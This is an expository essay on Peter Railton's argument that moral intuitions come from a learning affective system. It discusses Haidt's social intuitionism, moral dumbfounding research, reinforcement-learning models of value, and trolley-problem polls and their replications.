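# Moral intuition as learning in Peter Railton's "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale"

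## Haidt's account of moral judgment and Railton's answer

A moral intuition is an assessment of an act or a person as right or wrong that comes to mind without deliberation and feels compelling, though its source is hard to state. Philosophers often rely on intuitions. Most of them count it against a theory if it implies that some plainly monstrous act is permissible. Around 2000, psychologists began tracing these reactions to the affective system, the brain processes that assign positive or negative value to things and direct attention, motivation and action accordingly. Several of them concluded that moral intuitions are just quick gut reactions that people rationalize afterward.

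The philosopher Peter Railton replied in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, published in the journal *Ethics* in 2014. He argued that the affective system learns from experience, so its quick judgments may reflect information the person cannot put into words. His title is a pun on *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, a 2001 article by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In Haidt's image, the dog is intuition and emotion, and moral reasoning is the tail it wags.

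### The social intuitionist model

Haidt was arguing against a tradition whose leading figure was the developmental psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas, the best known of which asks whether Heinz should steal a drug that may save his dying wife. He thought the reasoning people offered produced their verdicts. On Haidt's social intuitionist model, by contrast, intuitions usually cause moral judgments, and reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards, often to other people.

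Haidt defines moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", with a feeling of good or bad, like or dislike, and no awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred anything. Moral reasoning is conscious work on information about people to reach a judgment, and the person is aware of at least a few of the steps. Haidt counts both as kinds of cognition and warns readers not to take the contrast as one between thought and emotion.

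The model has six causal links, which run between one person's intuition, judgment and reasoning and those of somebody else:

1. *Intuitive judgment.* An intuition produces the judgment, automatically and without effort.
2. *Post hoc reasoning.* The person then searches for arguments to support the judgment already made.
3. *Reasoned persuasion.* The person puts those arguments to others. Haidt suspects that when this works, it works by triggering new intuitions in the listener, and that logical force has little to do with it.
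4. *Social persuasion.* The bare fact that friends or allies have judged a certain way shifts a person's judgment, with no argument at all.
5. *Reasoned judgment.* A person reasons to a conclusion that overrides the first intuition. Haidt thinks this is rare and happens mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare.
6. *Private reflection.* Thinking the case over, for instance from another party's position, sets off a second intuition that conflicts with the first.

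Haidt thinks links 1 to 4 of his model account for most moral judgment. One of his four reasons is that people evaluate things quickly and constantly, even when they aren't reasoning. They register faces and words as good or bad within a quarter of a second. Another is that people reason in a biased way about things they care about. Students with firm views on the death penalty accepted research that supported their side uncritically and looked for flaws in research that didn't.

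People also invent explanations for what they do. Nisbett and Schachter gave volunteers a placebo pill along with electric shocks and told them the pill caused the same symptoms as the shocks. The volunteers tolerated four times as much shock as people who had not taken it, but only a quarter said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The others made up stories, such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a boy. Haidt's remaining reason is that people's actions follow moral emotion more closely than skill in moral reasoning. Psychopaths, for example, know the rules and understand what their acts do to others, but do not care.

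Haidt acknowledges that much of this evidence comes from outside morality, and he offers the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact. He and Thalia Wheatley tested moral judgment more directly. They hypnotized participants and told them they would feel a pang of disgust on reading a particular word, "take" for some and "often" for others. The participants then judged six mildly disgusting stories, and they condemned the characters more harshly when the story contained their word. So a feeling unrelated to an act can influence how people judge it morally. The experiment did not test whether the feelings behind ordinary moral judgments are also unrelated to the acts being judged.

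Haidt is less hostile to reason than he can be made to sound. In his model, three of the reasoning links (3, 5 and 6) have real effects on judgment. He describes how someone might go back and forth on abortion, which may feel wrong when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman, and build a case for each side until one of them feels right. He allows that philosophers sometimes follow an argument to a conclusion they find disturbing. He is also describing how people make moral judgments, not saying that they ought to make them that way.

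When Saltzstein and Kasachkoff attacked the model, Haidt protested in *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum* (2004) that their target was a stripped-down "possum" version. He denied that he had left out reasoning, reduced social influence to compliance or ignored development. He accepted two disputes as legitimate, one over the scope and nature of moral reasoning and the other over whether moral knowledge originates in innate ideas or in learning and reasoning. In the second dispute, he leans towards the innate. In 2001 he had called morality "better described as emergent than as learned", though he added that a culture has to shape it, largely in late childhood and adolescence.

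### Fast and slow

Haidt's model belongs to a wider picture of the mind that Railton also opposes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, effortful System 2, and blamed many errors of judgment on the fast system's inflexible reliance on limited information. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, applied a similar division to ethics. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), his reply to Railton, Greene compares intuitions to the automatic settings on a camera, which are efficient but inflexible. He compares deliberation to manual mode, which lets the photographer adjust everything but takes longer and leaves more room for mistakes. Greene thinks that a person can automatically feel horror at an act and still decide in favour of it, but that most people go along with the horror.

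### What Railton claims

Railton describes the opposing view as one on which moral intuitions are "fast", "automatic" and "button-pushing" responses. Against it he sets a body of research in affective neuroscience. Reconstructed step by step, his argument runs:

1. Moral intuitions are spontaneous assessments that come largely from the affective system.
2. The affective system is a flexible learning system. It builds and keeps revising an "evaluative landscape", a many-sided representation of how good or bad things are, which guides decision and action.
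3. Given broad experience, such a system comes to respond to the features of a situation that matter, including features the person cannot name. Railton's word for this fit is *attunement*.
4. Most people have a lifetime of experience of how human beings treat one another and what comes of it.
5. So a moral intuition can carry information about what matters in a case, and it deserves some weight as evidence even when the person cannot explain it.

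Railton and Haidt both accept premise 1, that intuition and affect come first and explicit reasons often come later, if at all. But Railton rejects the inference that the resulting judgment is unintelligent. His argument depends mainly on premise 2, an empirical claim about how brains use prediction errors to make better predictions.

In a passage that Greene quotes, Railton grants that learning and empathy give only "prima facie, defeasible" justification, the kind that further evidence can overturn, and that impoverished, unrepresentative or biased experience will produce responses with the same faults. Greene objects that these faults are the main factor in responses to the moral questions people actually fight about. In a 2016 lecture at Rice University, according to Blumenthal-Barby in *In Defense of Intuition*, Railton similarly told his audience to give intuitions more attention and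 to probe them, and warned against accepting them blindly.

Railton disagrees with Haidt less than the pun in the paper's title suggests. Haidt had written that the roots of human intelligence and virtue lie in perception and intuition, operations he called "quick, effortless, and generally quite accurate". This is close to Railton's own view, but the two differ in two ways. Haidt explains moral intuitions as built-in responses that mature and are shaped by culture, while Railton explains them through continued learning. They also interpret a failure to give reasons very differently. Haidt likens someone who keeps to a verdict after every argument for it has failed to a lawyer defending a client, whereas Railton thinks the person may be responding to something real.

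### The lawyer who changes her style

Railton's main illustration is a fictional story about a defence attorney in the middle of a murder trial. As Greene retells it, she has given the jury overwhelmingly strong evidence but senses that she is not reaching them. The feeling grows stronger and discourages her trademark detached, meticulous manner, which the jurors have been taking as cold and condescending. She eventually drops that manner, looks each juror in the eye, speaks from conviction and wins the case.

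The story is meant to show that intuitions need not be reflexes. Her sense of the jury is an intuition by any ordinary standard, since she did not infer it and could not at first have said what it was based on. But it built up over the course of the trial and went against her most practised habit, so it was neither fast nor habitual. It also worked together with reasoning. She noticed the feeling, wondered what it meant and adjusted her plan, which Greene calls an extended dialogue between conscious thought and gut feeling. He adds a parallel from research on chess, where experts see certain moves as good and never consider the bad ones that weaker players favour.

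Railton's story about the lawyer is weak evidence, because he invented her and could let her be right. It does show that an intuition can be slow, contrary to habit and open to reflection, which is enough to answer anyone who defines intuition as fast and rigid. The example also favors his view, because trial lawyers watch juries for years and hear the verdicts. It is less obvious that anybody gets feedback that good on whether their moral judgments are correct.

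### Julie and Mark

Haidt's article opens with a much-debated case. Julie and Mark, who are brother and sister, are travelling in France on summer vacation from college. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide it would be interesting and fun to make love. Julie is on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Haidt asks whether what they did was OK.

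Most people say at once that the siblings were wrong to have sex, and then start looking for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They say the siblings will suffer for it, though the story rules that out. Many end by saying that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is. This is moral dumbfounding, which means holding to a moral judgment while being unable to give a reason that survives questioning. Haidt takes it as evidence of how people make moral judgments. On his account, a flash of revulsion produced the judgment and the reasons played no part, so people keep the judgment even when their reasons are refuted.

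Railton's reply, in Greene's summary, is that the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. Things turned out well, but they were not justified in counting on that. Whether an act is reckless depends on what the people involved could expect beforehand, and the story specifies only what happened afterwards. Pointing out that no harm resulted therefore does not answer someone who is uneasy about the risk. A person with long experience of families might well feel that risk strongly and still struggle to answer when an interviewer asks what the harm was. *Dumbfounded by the Facts?* (2023), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, contains the related objection that describing these respondents as dumbfounded already presupposes a substantial view of what moral reasoning is.

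Still, a good reason for a judgment need not be its cause. Someone moved only by disgust at incest would also condemn the siblings, even if the risk were zero. So it matters whether people believe the story's happy ending.

### Do people believe that nobody gets hurt?

The original dumbfounding result comes from interviews with about thirty University of Virginia undergraduates. Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy wrote it up in 2000 but never published it in a peer-reviewed journal. At first, 20% of the students said the act was OK, and 32% did after an interviewer argued against the objectors. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reexamined the case with three new studies.

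In the first, 24 undergraduates read the story and rated how believable they found its assurances, from 0 to 100. They readily accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (a mean of 83), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (about 25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one assurance 40 or lower.

The second study was an interview with 28 students, modelled on Haidt's. Twenty-one disapproved of the act. The interviewer gave these students a printed list of reasons, and the most popular, chosen by 12, was that the act *could have* harmed the siblings emotionally. This is close to Railton's point about risk. The interviewer then recited the precautions and said it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the students who heard this changed their verdict, but most gave up their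 reasons, and 15 of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

By Haidt's criteria, 21 participants were dumbfounded. Yet when Royzman and colleagues asked them whether they could believe that nothing bad would follow, all 21 said no. Seventeen had contradicted themselves in this way, and when the interviewer pointed this out, all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to drop them or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. Some had even given up reasons that the interviewer's speech did not address. Of the ten who had objected that incest breaks a moral rule, seven declared themselves dumbfounded after hearing that nobody was hurt.

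In the third study, the team surveyed 53 students three times over a semester to find anyone who truly lacked a reason. To qualify, a student had to believe both that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen qualified, and four of them had said the act was not OK. In follow-up interviews, one of the four withdrew the verdict and another withdrew the principle. A third said he had only been reporting the prevailing norm. That left one of the 53 students who fit the definition of moral dumbfounding.

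In the third study, Royzman and colleagues put students' disgust and their doubts about the relationship into the same statistical model, and only the doubts predicted disapproval. This result is awkward for Haidt, but it is less clear that it helps Railton, because the experimenters conclude that the rationalists were right and that people have ordinary reasons and reason from them. An affective system that had learned what happens in families would produce the same doubts, and the data do not distinguish the two accounts. The direction of cause is also open. The students gave their verdict four weeks before anyone asked what they believed about harm, and the experimenters concede that people may infer harm from a prior sense that something is wrong.

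Later work suggests that one in 53 underestimates how often people run out of reasons. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) identified two measurable signs of dumbfounding: admitting to having no reason, and making an unsupported declaration such as "it's just wrong". Their participants judged four scenarios rather than one. In the final pair of studies, 20% and 16% showed dumbfounding, or 32% and 24% if unsupported declarations count. The rates varied with the measure and with whether people faced an interviewer or a computer.

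These figures don't really conflict with Royzman's, because McHugh's team counted people who gave no reason, while Royzman's team first removed everyone who seemed to have one. Which test is better depends on whether agreeing with a reason shows that the judgment is based on it. *Reasons or Rationalisations*, a later paper by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, examines the role of such principles.

Railton's account is compatible with either estimate of how common dumbfounding is. If it is rare, Haidt loses his best evidence, and if it is fairly common, Railton can explain it, since people can be good at recognising something without knowing what they go by. The dumbfounding researchers have moved somewhat towards this view. In *Moral Judgment as Categorization* (2021), McHugh and colleagues treat judgments of right and wrong as a learned skill of sorting things into categories to suit the context.

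## How feelings can learn

The kind of learning Railton attributes to the affective system is simple enough to write as an equation, and neuroscientists have recorded brain activity that closely resembles it.

### Prediction error

A learner about to act expects a certain result. If the result is better or worse than expected, the difference is the *prediction error*. The learner then moves its expectation part of the way towards what happened. The next time, the same action feels a little more or less attractive, and the learner is more or less inclined to do it.

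The simplest form of the rule is:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value the learner currently attaches to an action, r is the reward the action brings, and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error goes into correcting V. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V.

Suppose a rat presses a lever for food worth 10, the lever's value starts at 0, and α is 0.2. The first press produces an error of 10, and the value rises to 2. The second produces an error of 8, and the value rises to 3.6. After the third, it is 4.88. The steps shrink because each press surprises the rat less than the one before, and the value eventually settles close to 10. The rat never needs to work out why the lever produces food.

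Often the reward comes several steps after the action that made it possible. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by letting arrival in a promising situation count as a reward. Its prediction error is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner leaves, s′ is the one it enters, and r is any reward it gets in moving between them. V(s) and V(s′) are their values, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. The learner then adds αδ to V(s). Greene describes a rat that has found cheese by turning right out of a red room and later enters the red room from a blue one. Suppose the red room has a value of 5, the blue room has a value of 0, and γ is 0.9. Then δ is 0 + 4.5 − 0 = 4.5, and with α at 0.2 the blue room's value rises to 0.9, though the rat has never eaten anything there. Value spreads backwards, room by room, until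 the rat can get through the maze by doing what feels best at each turn.

The best-known evidence that brains work roughly this way comes from Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), whom Greene lists among the sources of Railton's 2014 paper. They drew on recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead and barely responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped when it was due. This pattern matches δ, which is positive for a pleasant surprise, zero when things go as expected, and negative for a disappointment.

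Behrens and colleagues (2007), also on Greene's list, showed that people adjust their learning rate. Participants chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward stayed steady for one stretch and kept switching in another. They gave recent outcomes more weight when the chances kept switching. This makes sense because an odd result is probably noise in a steady environment, but in a changing one it may mean the old expectation is out of date.

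Railton (2017) adds in *Moral Learning* that neurons in foraging animals track the size of a reward separately from its risk, and that the brain combines the two when the animal chooses. This matters for the case of Julie and Mark because Railton thinks people who condemn the siblings are responding to a risk. But the monkeys were learning about juice and Behrens's volunteers about money, and an animal could be very good at this kind of learning without having any morality.

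### Habits and models

The rat with the lever is a *model-free* learner. It attaches value directly to an action based on past rewards, without representing what the action leads to. A *model-based* learner represents how actions lead to outcomes and evaluates an action by predicting its consequences.

Model-free and model-based learning give different results when the food becomes worthless. The model-free value of the lever stays at 4.88 at first, because the rat has not yet had a prediction error. If the rat presses again and gets nothing it wants, the value falls by a fifth, to 3.90. After ten such presses it is still about 0.5. A model-based rat represents that the lever brings food and that the food is now worth nothing, so the lever's value drops to zero before the rat presses it again.

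Psychologists have run this test, which they call *devaluation*. In the version that Greene takes from the psychologist Fiery Cushman, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters take it away from the lever, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it straight back. Depending partly on how long it has trained, the rat may start pressing again for food it doesn't want. In a related case, experimenters lace the food with something that causes nausea a few hours later. A rat with a long habit of eating that food may need several bouts of nausea before it stops, while a rat with little training stops sooner.

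An animal with a model still sometimes acts from habit, because a model takes memory to store and effort to search, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Where actions and rewards stay the same, a fully trained habit picks the best action just as well, with less memory and effort. So control tends to pass from the model to the habit as training goes on, and this hurts the animal only when something changes.

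Both kinds of control can operate in a person at once. Railton describes going down to his cellar to replace a burned-out light bulb. Although he knows the bulb is dead and has fetched a new one, he flips the switch at the top of the stairs.

### Maps and short cuts

If all affective learning were model-free, moral intuitions would be habits of feeling, and Railton's view would be hard to defend. He therefore relies heavily on evidence that quite simple animals build models and use them quickly, without anything like conscious reasoning.

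Much of this evidence comes from the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and navigation. Many of its cells fire when a rat is in a particular place, so experimenters can tell from the firing which place the brain is representing. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from rats approaching a choice point in a maze they had explored. The activity represented places ahead of the rat, first along one possible path and then along the other. As Railton reports the results, if the rat chose an arm and did not hear the expected click of the food tray, cells representing the other arm could become active, and the rat would turn round. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (2019), Kay, Chung and colleagues later found activity alternating between two upcoming paths about eight times a second.

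The activity also continues when the rat rests. Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues studied this "replay" in *Hippocampal replay is not a simple function of experience* (2010). Their rats always ran from the central arm of a maze into the left or the right arm. Replay did not favour the routes the rats had run most often, and some sequences ran directly from the left arm to the right, a short cut that no rat had taken. Railton concludes that the animals were exploring the maze mentally and preparing new responses from partial information.

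Researchers disagree about how much of this amounts to planning. In the simulations in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, short cuts appear when a virtual rat reactivates stored experiences partly at random, without a goal. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* attributes replay of a maze arm the rat has not just visited to memory cued by context. By contrast, *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* reports that replay represented an efficient path before the rats began to use it, and that the rats needed this replay for the new behaviour to last. It seems safe to say that a rat's brain joins separate experiences into routes the rat has never run, but it is less certain that the rat compares those routes in order to choose between them.

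Railton needs only the safer claim for his account of intuition. He describes an intuition as the conscious summary of what a complicated underlying model produces. A native speaker can hear at once that a sentence is odd, even when nobody has said it before and the speaker can't state the rule it breaks. Railton thinks people have a similar *causal-evaluative model* of social life, a learned representation of what would happen in a situation, who is acting and why, and how good or bad each part is. Someone relying on such a model could respond sensibly to an unfamiliar case without being able to give a reason.

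### From value to morality

Rats in a maze are learning what is good for rats. To call any learning moral, Railton needs a standard of success that does not assume one moral theory is correct. Railton proposes six features of a moral point of view that he thinks rival theories share:

1. It is impartial.
2. It is general.
3. It is consistent, so that like cases get like treatment.
4. It does not rest on anyone's special authority.
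5. It guides thought and action, and not merely as a means to something else.
6. It gives weight to the harm or benefit of everyone affected.

Railton thinks scientific inquiry broadly shares the first five criteria, and that only the sixth, impartial concern with harm and benefit, is peculiar to morality. Some utilitarians hold that morality consists entirely of this concern, but theories based on duty or virtue also give harm and benefit some weight, so Railton thinks he can include the criterion without taking sides. The list still isn't perfectly neutral, since someone who believes that acts are wrong because God forbids them would reject the fourth criterion.

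Railton takes his main idea about how people come to meet these criteria from David Hume. Hume asked how people reach general beliefs about causes, and about virtue and vice, when they experience only particular events. He answered that the mind *projects*, extending familiar patterns to new cases and then dropping the expectations that experience contradicts. Railton sees learning from prediction error as the modern version of this. Hume's other mechanism was *sympathy*, which lets people simulate what it is like to be someone else or their own future self. Through sympathy, people come to approve of actions and traits that do good generally, including those that bring them no benefit.

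Brain imaging provides some evidence for sympathy, since receiving a mild shock, imagining one, and watching another person receive one activate similar though not identical parts of the affective system. Researchers have also found brain signals that track errors in predicting whether another person is trustworthy, as well as errors in predicting food and money. So the affective system could in principle learn about how people treat each other.

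Railton argues that feelings can learn to be impartial because a self-centred picture of the world leads to bad predictions. Infants depend almost entirely on adults, and an adult's behaviour is easier to predict from the adult's state of mind than from the infant's own. Even a child who is an adult's favourite today does well to notice the favouritism, because favourites change. Railton thinks children build evaluations of people and actions that do not depend on their own position, just as a rat's map represents the maze from no particular position in it.

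This is a good argument for representing other people's interests accurately, but a weaker one for caring about them, since a con artist also needs an accurate model of other people. Railton recognizes this problem and cites evidence from developmental psychology that children care about others for their own sake.

### What infants do

In the best-known experiments, infants watch a puppet show in which one googly-eyed shape struggles to climb a hill and another either helps it up or pushes it back. In the studies by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues that Railton cites, infants in their first year preferred the helper. By eight months they preferred a puppet that hindered a hinderer, so they were not simply choosing whoever had been nice. Other research finds that at nine or ten months, infants who see someone in distress are starting to attend more to that person than to their own upset. By 12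 to 16 months they try to find out what is wrong and to help, without reward or encouragement.

By the age of three or four, children in many cultures treat a moral wrong as more serious than a breach of social rules, and they resist hurting someone when the only reason is an adult's new rule. Presumably, most parents have never taught them this distinction. From about six, a few children in meat-eating families refuse meat, and they cite animal suffering more often than children raised as vegetarians do. They seem unlikely to have picked this up from their family's norms.

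Railton also has to show that this concern is not really self-concern. If children comfort others only to end their own discomfort, they fail the fifth and sixth criteria. Kant dismissed sympathy for roughly this reason. Railton replies with studies of adults, who feel a flash of distress at another person's pain but soon shift to taking that person's perspective. He also cites an experiment in which adults, on the whole, paid more to spare a stranger an electric shock than to spare themselves one.

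Haidt used psychopaths as evidence that feeling matters more than reasoning. Railton suggests that psychopathy may be partly a learning disorder. People with psychopathic traits process unpleasant feelings poorly, so they learn less from bad outcomes, and they harm themselves as well as others.

None of this establishes that infants *learn* to be moral. Railton admits that nobody knows the mechanisms behind their early reactions to help and harm. Hamlin herself has presented the puppet studies as evidence for an innate moral core, and a preference that appears within months of birth fits her reading at least as well as Railton's. The finding is also less secure than when he wrote, because a large multi-laboratory replication published by the ManyBabies consortium in 2024 found no overall preference for the helper.

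Impartiality has the weakest support of the six criteria. Railton cites a study by Hamlin's group in which infants preferred puppets that *harmed* others who were unlike the infant. He answers with evidence that adults often cooperate with strangers by default, but this does not explain how partial infants become less partial adults. Evidence that older children depart from what authorities and families tell them supports him better, but it does not show that prediction errors produced the change. In the abstract *Moral Learning as a Fundamental Cognitive Capacity*, Railton presents the step from foraging to morality as a question, which seems about right.

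### Flexible learning, rigid feelings

Greene accepts nearly all of this neuroscience, but he objects that Railton conflates two kinds of flexibility. A learning process may be flexible in *forming* an intuition, because it takes in many experiences over many years, but the intuition may still be rigid when the person *uses* it. People can override their horror at an act, as Greene allows, but they still feel it. Similarly, in the lever example, the value of 4.88 came from a process that responded to every press, but it is wrong as soon as the food loses its worth.

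Following Cushman and the psychologist Molly Crockett, Greene thinks many moral intuitions are model-free. The best evidence for this is close to a devaluation test on humans. Cushman and colleagues (2012) asked people to perform actions that looked violent but that they knew were harmless, such as hitting a trouser leg with only a plastic pipe inside, or pulling the trigger of a fake gun pointed at the experimenter's face. People were still averse to doing these things. Their feeling seems to attach to the action itself, as the rat's does to the lever.

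Greene concedes in a footnote that some model-based judgments are also fast and intuitive. Rats find their way with a mental map, presumably without deliberating, and people understand new sentences effortlessly. Some moral intuitions may also be model-based and free of some of the limits of habit, so a quick intuition is not necessarily a habit.

Greene then takes back part of the concession. If the grammar of English changed tomorrow, he argues, the newly correct sentences would keep sounding wrong for a long time, whereas someone who hears that a party has moved can change their route at once. An unconscious model may be rigid simply because conscious thought cannot edit it directly. Greene wonders whether his argument depends entirely on the distinction between fast and slow thinking.

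The grammar example seems right, but it concerns a change in the rules. Moral intuitions more often have to adjust to a change in the facts, and they can do so quickly. Suppose an onlooker sees a man shove a stranger to the ground, and then notices the car that would have hit her. The onlooker's indignation disappears almost immediately. Railton can say that the onlooker's model now includes the new fact. Greene can reply that the onlooker has merely reclassified the shove as a rescue, which has its own stored value. Everyday examples like this can't settle which explanation is right. That would take something closer to Cushman's experiment, which holds the action fixed and changes only its consequences.

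Raia (2025), in *Controlled and Automatic Processes in Moral Decision-Making*, criticizes Greene on different grounds. Raia argues that deliberation trains intuition over time, so that someone who has thought hard about a kind of case will later respond to features they used to miss. On this view, a moral intuition is more like a skill than a habit. Such training makes a quick judgment less likely to miss something important, but it does not answer Greene's point about the moment of use, because even a well-trained intuition may be slow to adjust when the facts change.

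Railton has his own argument that some moral intuitions are more than habits. Model-free values do change, though slowly. If the cellar light stays broken for weeks, he will eventually stop flipping the switch. But philosophers have spent years on trolley problems, hypothetical cases in which killing one person would save five, and they still feel that some ways of killing the one are much worse than others. Railton thinks a mere habit would have faded by now.

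The update rule suggests a weakness in this argument. A model-free value falls only when an action turns out worse than expected, but a philosopher thinking about a trolley never acts or sees five people walk away. Without an outcome there is no prediction error, so the old value can survive any amount of thinking. Railton could answer that imagined outcomes also train the affective system, as replay may do for a resting rat. But if they do, decades of imagining the five survivors should have weakened the feeling, unless it responds to something besides the number of deaths.

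## Trolley cases and when to trust an intuition

Trolley problems are useful to Railton because people's verdicts on them are firm and persistent, yet few people can explain them. He uses six. In each of them, you can save five people at the cost of one innocent life:

- *Switch.* A runaway trolley is heading for five workers. If you push a lever, it turns onto a sidetrack and kills one worker there.
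- *Footbridge.* You can stop the trolley only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into its path.
- *Loop.* A lever sends the trolley onto a side loop that rejoins the main track before it reaches the five. A large worker is standing on the loop, and his weight will stop the trolley.
- *Bus.* A suicide bomber is rushing at the closing doors of a crowded bus. If you push a large man into him, both fall outside and the bomb kills them. If you don't, it kills five passengers.
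- *Wave.* You wave to the five workers, who step off the track to safety. Another worker also sees you wave, steps onto the track and dies.
- *Beckon.* You beckon to a large man who can't see the trolley. He steps onto the track, and his body stops it.

Switch, Footbridge and Loop come from an older literature begun by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. Railton devised the other three cases. His 2017 paper *Moral Learning* gives the wording of all six, with poll results. He had already used Beckon in the 2016 lecture that Blumenthal-Barby reported, and Greene discusses Bus in his reply to the 2014 article.

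Most people would push the lever in Switch but not the man in Footbridge. Experiments by Greene's group suggested that much of the difference comes from *personal force*, the use of one's own muscles on the victim. Cushman explains the effect of force by model-free learning. People have often seen violent shoves end badly, so they have stored a negative value for shoving but not for pushing a lever. If that were the whole explanation, people should reject any rescue that involves shoving someone and accept any that doesn't. Railton looked for exceptions to both predictions.

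### The classroom polls

Railton put the cases to students in his introductory ethics classes. They answered anonymously on hand-held remotes, usually within half a minute, and then saw the results. He also asked whether they would trust a roommate or friend more, less or the same if that person had acted this way. Between 33 and 45 students answered each question.

| Case | What you do | The one death is | Should do it | Would trust the person less |
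|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | push a lever | a side effect | 85% | 18% |
| Footbridge | push a man | a means | 41% | 78% |
| Loop | push a lever | a means | 90% | – |
| Bus | push a man | a means | 70% | 20% |
| Wave | wave | a side effect | 87% | 13% |
| Beckon | beckon | a means | 42% | 79% |

Personal force does not explain these answers. Most of the students would shove the man in Bus, and most would not beckon, although beckoning takes no force and looks much like waving.

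Railton infers that people are judging what kind of person would do such a thing. He speculates that a student who hears one of these cases quickly simulates the act, including how it would feel, how it would look to others and how hard it would be to defend afterwards. Bystanders might well shout at someone to throw the switch, but it is hard to imagine them shouting "throw the man". Someone who could push the man without strong inner resistance probably has unusual feelings, which is a reason to trust them less.

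On Railton's account, beckoning takes the same coldness, because it works only if the victim trusts the gesture. Railton asked the students which potential victims seemed closest to them in imagination. In Beckon, 65% named the man who would die, compared with 58% in Footbridge and 16% in Wave. In Bus, 53% named the five passengers. Railton thinks that when bombers threaten a whole city, pushing the man can feel like a desperate act of group self-defence. Bus was the only case where the most common answer, given by 41% of students, was that they would have more trust in the person who acted.

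Railton argues that disapproval of pushing doesn't fully explain why the students distrusted the pusher. In the class, 41% had said they should push the man in Footbridge, yet 78% said they would have less trust in someone who pushed him, and nobody said they would have more. If the same students answered both questions, at least 19% of the class approved of the act and still distrusted the person who did it. Railton also cites studies in which people more willing to push scored higher on measures of psychopathy, and one in which willingness to push rose with blood alcohol. The students' distrust may therefore reflect real traits of people who would push.

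Railton then removed the individual agent by asking whether self-driving cars should be programmed to swerve away from five pedestrians. 82% said yes if the car would kill one pedestrian instead, but only 38% if it would kill its own rider. The gap resembled the one between Switch and Footbridge. At the next class, two thirds of the students said they had pictured themselves inside the car. After they saw that result, support for sacrificing the rider rose to 57%, and a week later it was 63%. Railton takes the quick change as a sign that the trolley verdicts last because they concern a person's psychology, which a general rule for cars leaves out. A simpler explanation is that the students had been favouring themselves and stopped once they noticed.

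Railton says his polls are no substitute for controlled experiments. The class voted against beckoning by only about 22 to 16, and seeing earlier results may have pushed students towards consistent answers. The contrast with Wave, where about 33 of 38 said yes, is too large to put down to chance, but Wave and Beckon differ in more than the gesture.

### Waving, beckoning and killing as a means

The man's death stops the trolley in Beckon but contributes nothing to the rescue in Wave. Many philosophers think it is worse to harm someone as a means than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect, and this distinction could explain the polls without reference to gestures. Railton saw the difference and answered with Loop, in which the death is also a means, yet 90% of his students approved.

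McHugh, Francis and colleagues doubted that answer in *To beckon or not to beckon* (2024). In an earlier study of 2,612 people, only 56% approved of acting in Loop, compared with 89% in Switch. McHugh and colleagues also objected that Railton had polled only his own students, in groups no larger than 45, although his paper reports one end-of-term poll of 54.

For Study 1, they wrote the two missing versions. In the new Wave, you wave to a lone worker, who steps onto the track and stops the trolley with his body. In the new Beckon, you beckon the five to safety, and another worker sees you and steps into danger. The 305 participants, students at the University of Limerick, each judged all four versions.

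Whether the death was a means or a side effect made a large difference, with a Cramér's V of 0.57 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The choice of gesture, waving or beckoning, made no difference (V = 0.002). Trust showed the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, participants' trust in a friend who acted averaged 5.25 when the death was a side effect and 3.92 when it was a means. It averaged 4.58 for both gestures.

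So Railton was wrong if he thought that beckoning is worse than waving in itself. Study 1 is less decisive against his explanation that appeals to trust. In both versions where the death is a means, you gesture to the victim, who relies on you and dies as a result. In both side-effect versions, you gesture to the five, and the victim happens to see. The new cases therefore change both whether the death is needed and whether you lure the person who dies. Railton had mentioned luring when he said that in Wave you count on the five to respond, but not on the sixth.

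Study 2 partly avoids this problem because several of its cases involve no luring. McHugh and colleagues recruited 2,213 people, mostly in Ireland, Britain and the United States, and gave each of them one version of a trolley case, Bus and two new scenarios. In *Car*, you can avoid five pedestrians by swerving into another car and killing someone in it. In *Escalator*, a bomber is riding up towards five people. Depending on the version, you can push someone down onto him, push someone aside to reach the emergency stop, or just press the stop, which leaves a person at the bottom to die in the blast.

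People were less likely to approve when a case involved personal force or killing as a means, and killing as a means had the larger effect (V = 0.23, against 0.10 for force). In the team's statistical model, approval is about 79% when a case has neither feature, 67% with force alone, 55% with killing as a means alone, and 47% with both.

Some cases did not fit this pattern. Most people approved of pushing in Bus whether the death was a side effect (71.8%) or a means (55.9%), but most rejected pushing someone onto the bomber in Escalator. In Car, it made no reliable difference whether the death was a means or a side effect. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people are used to jostling at bus doors and have little experience of shoving anyone down an escalator. They also warn that in every trolley case where the death is a means, people have to believe that one man's body can stop a trolley,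 and they may reject the plan partly because they doubt it would work.

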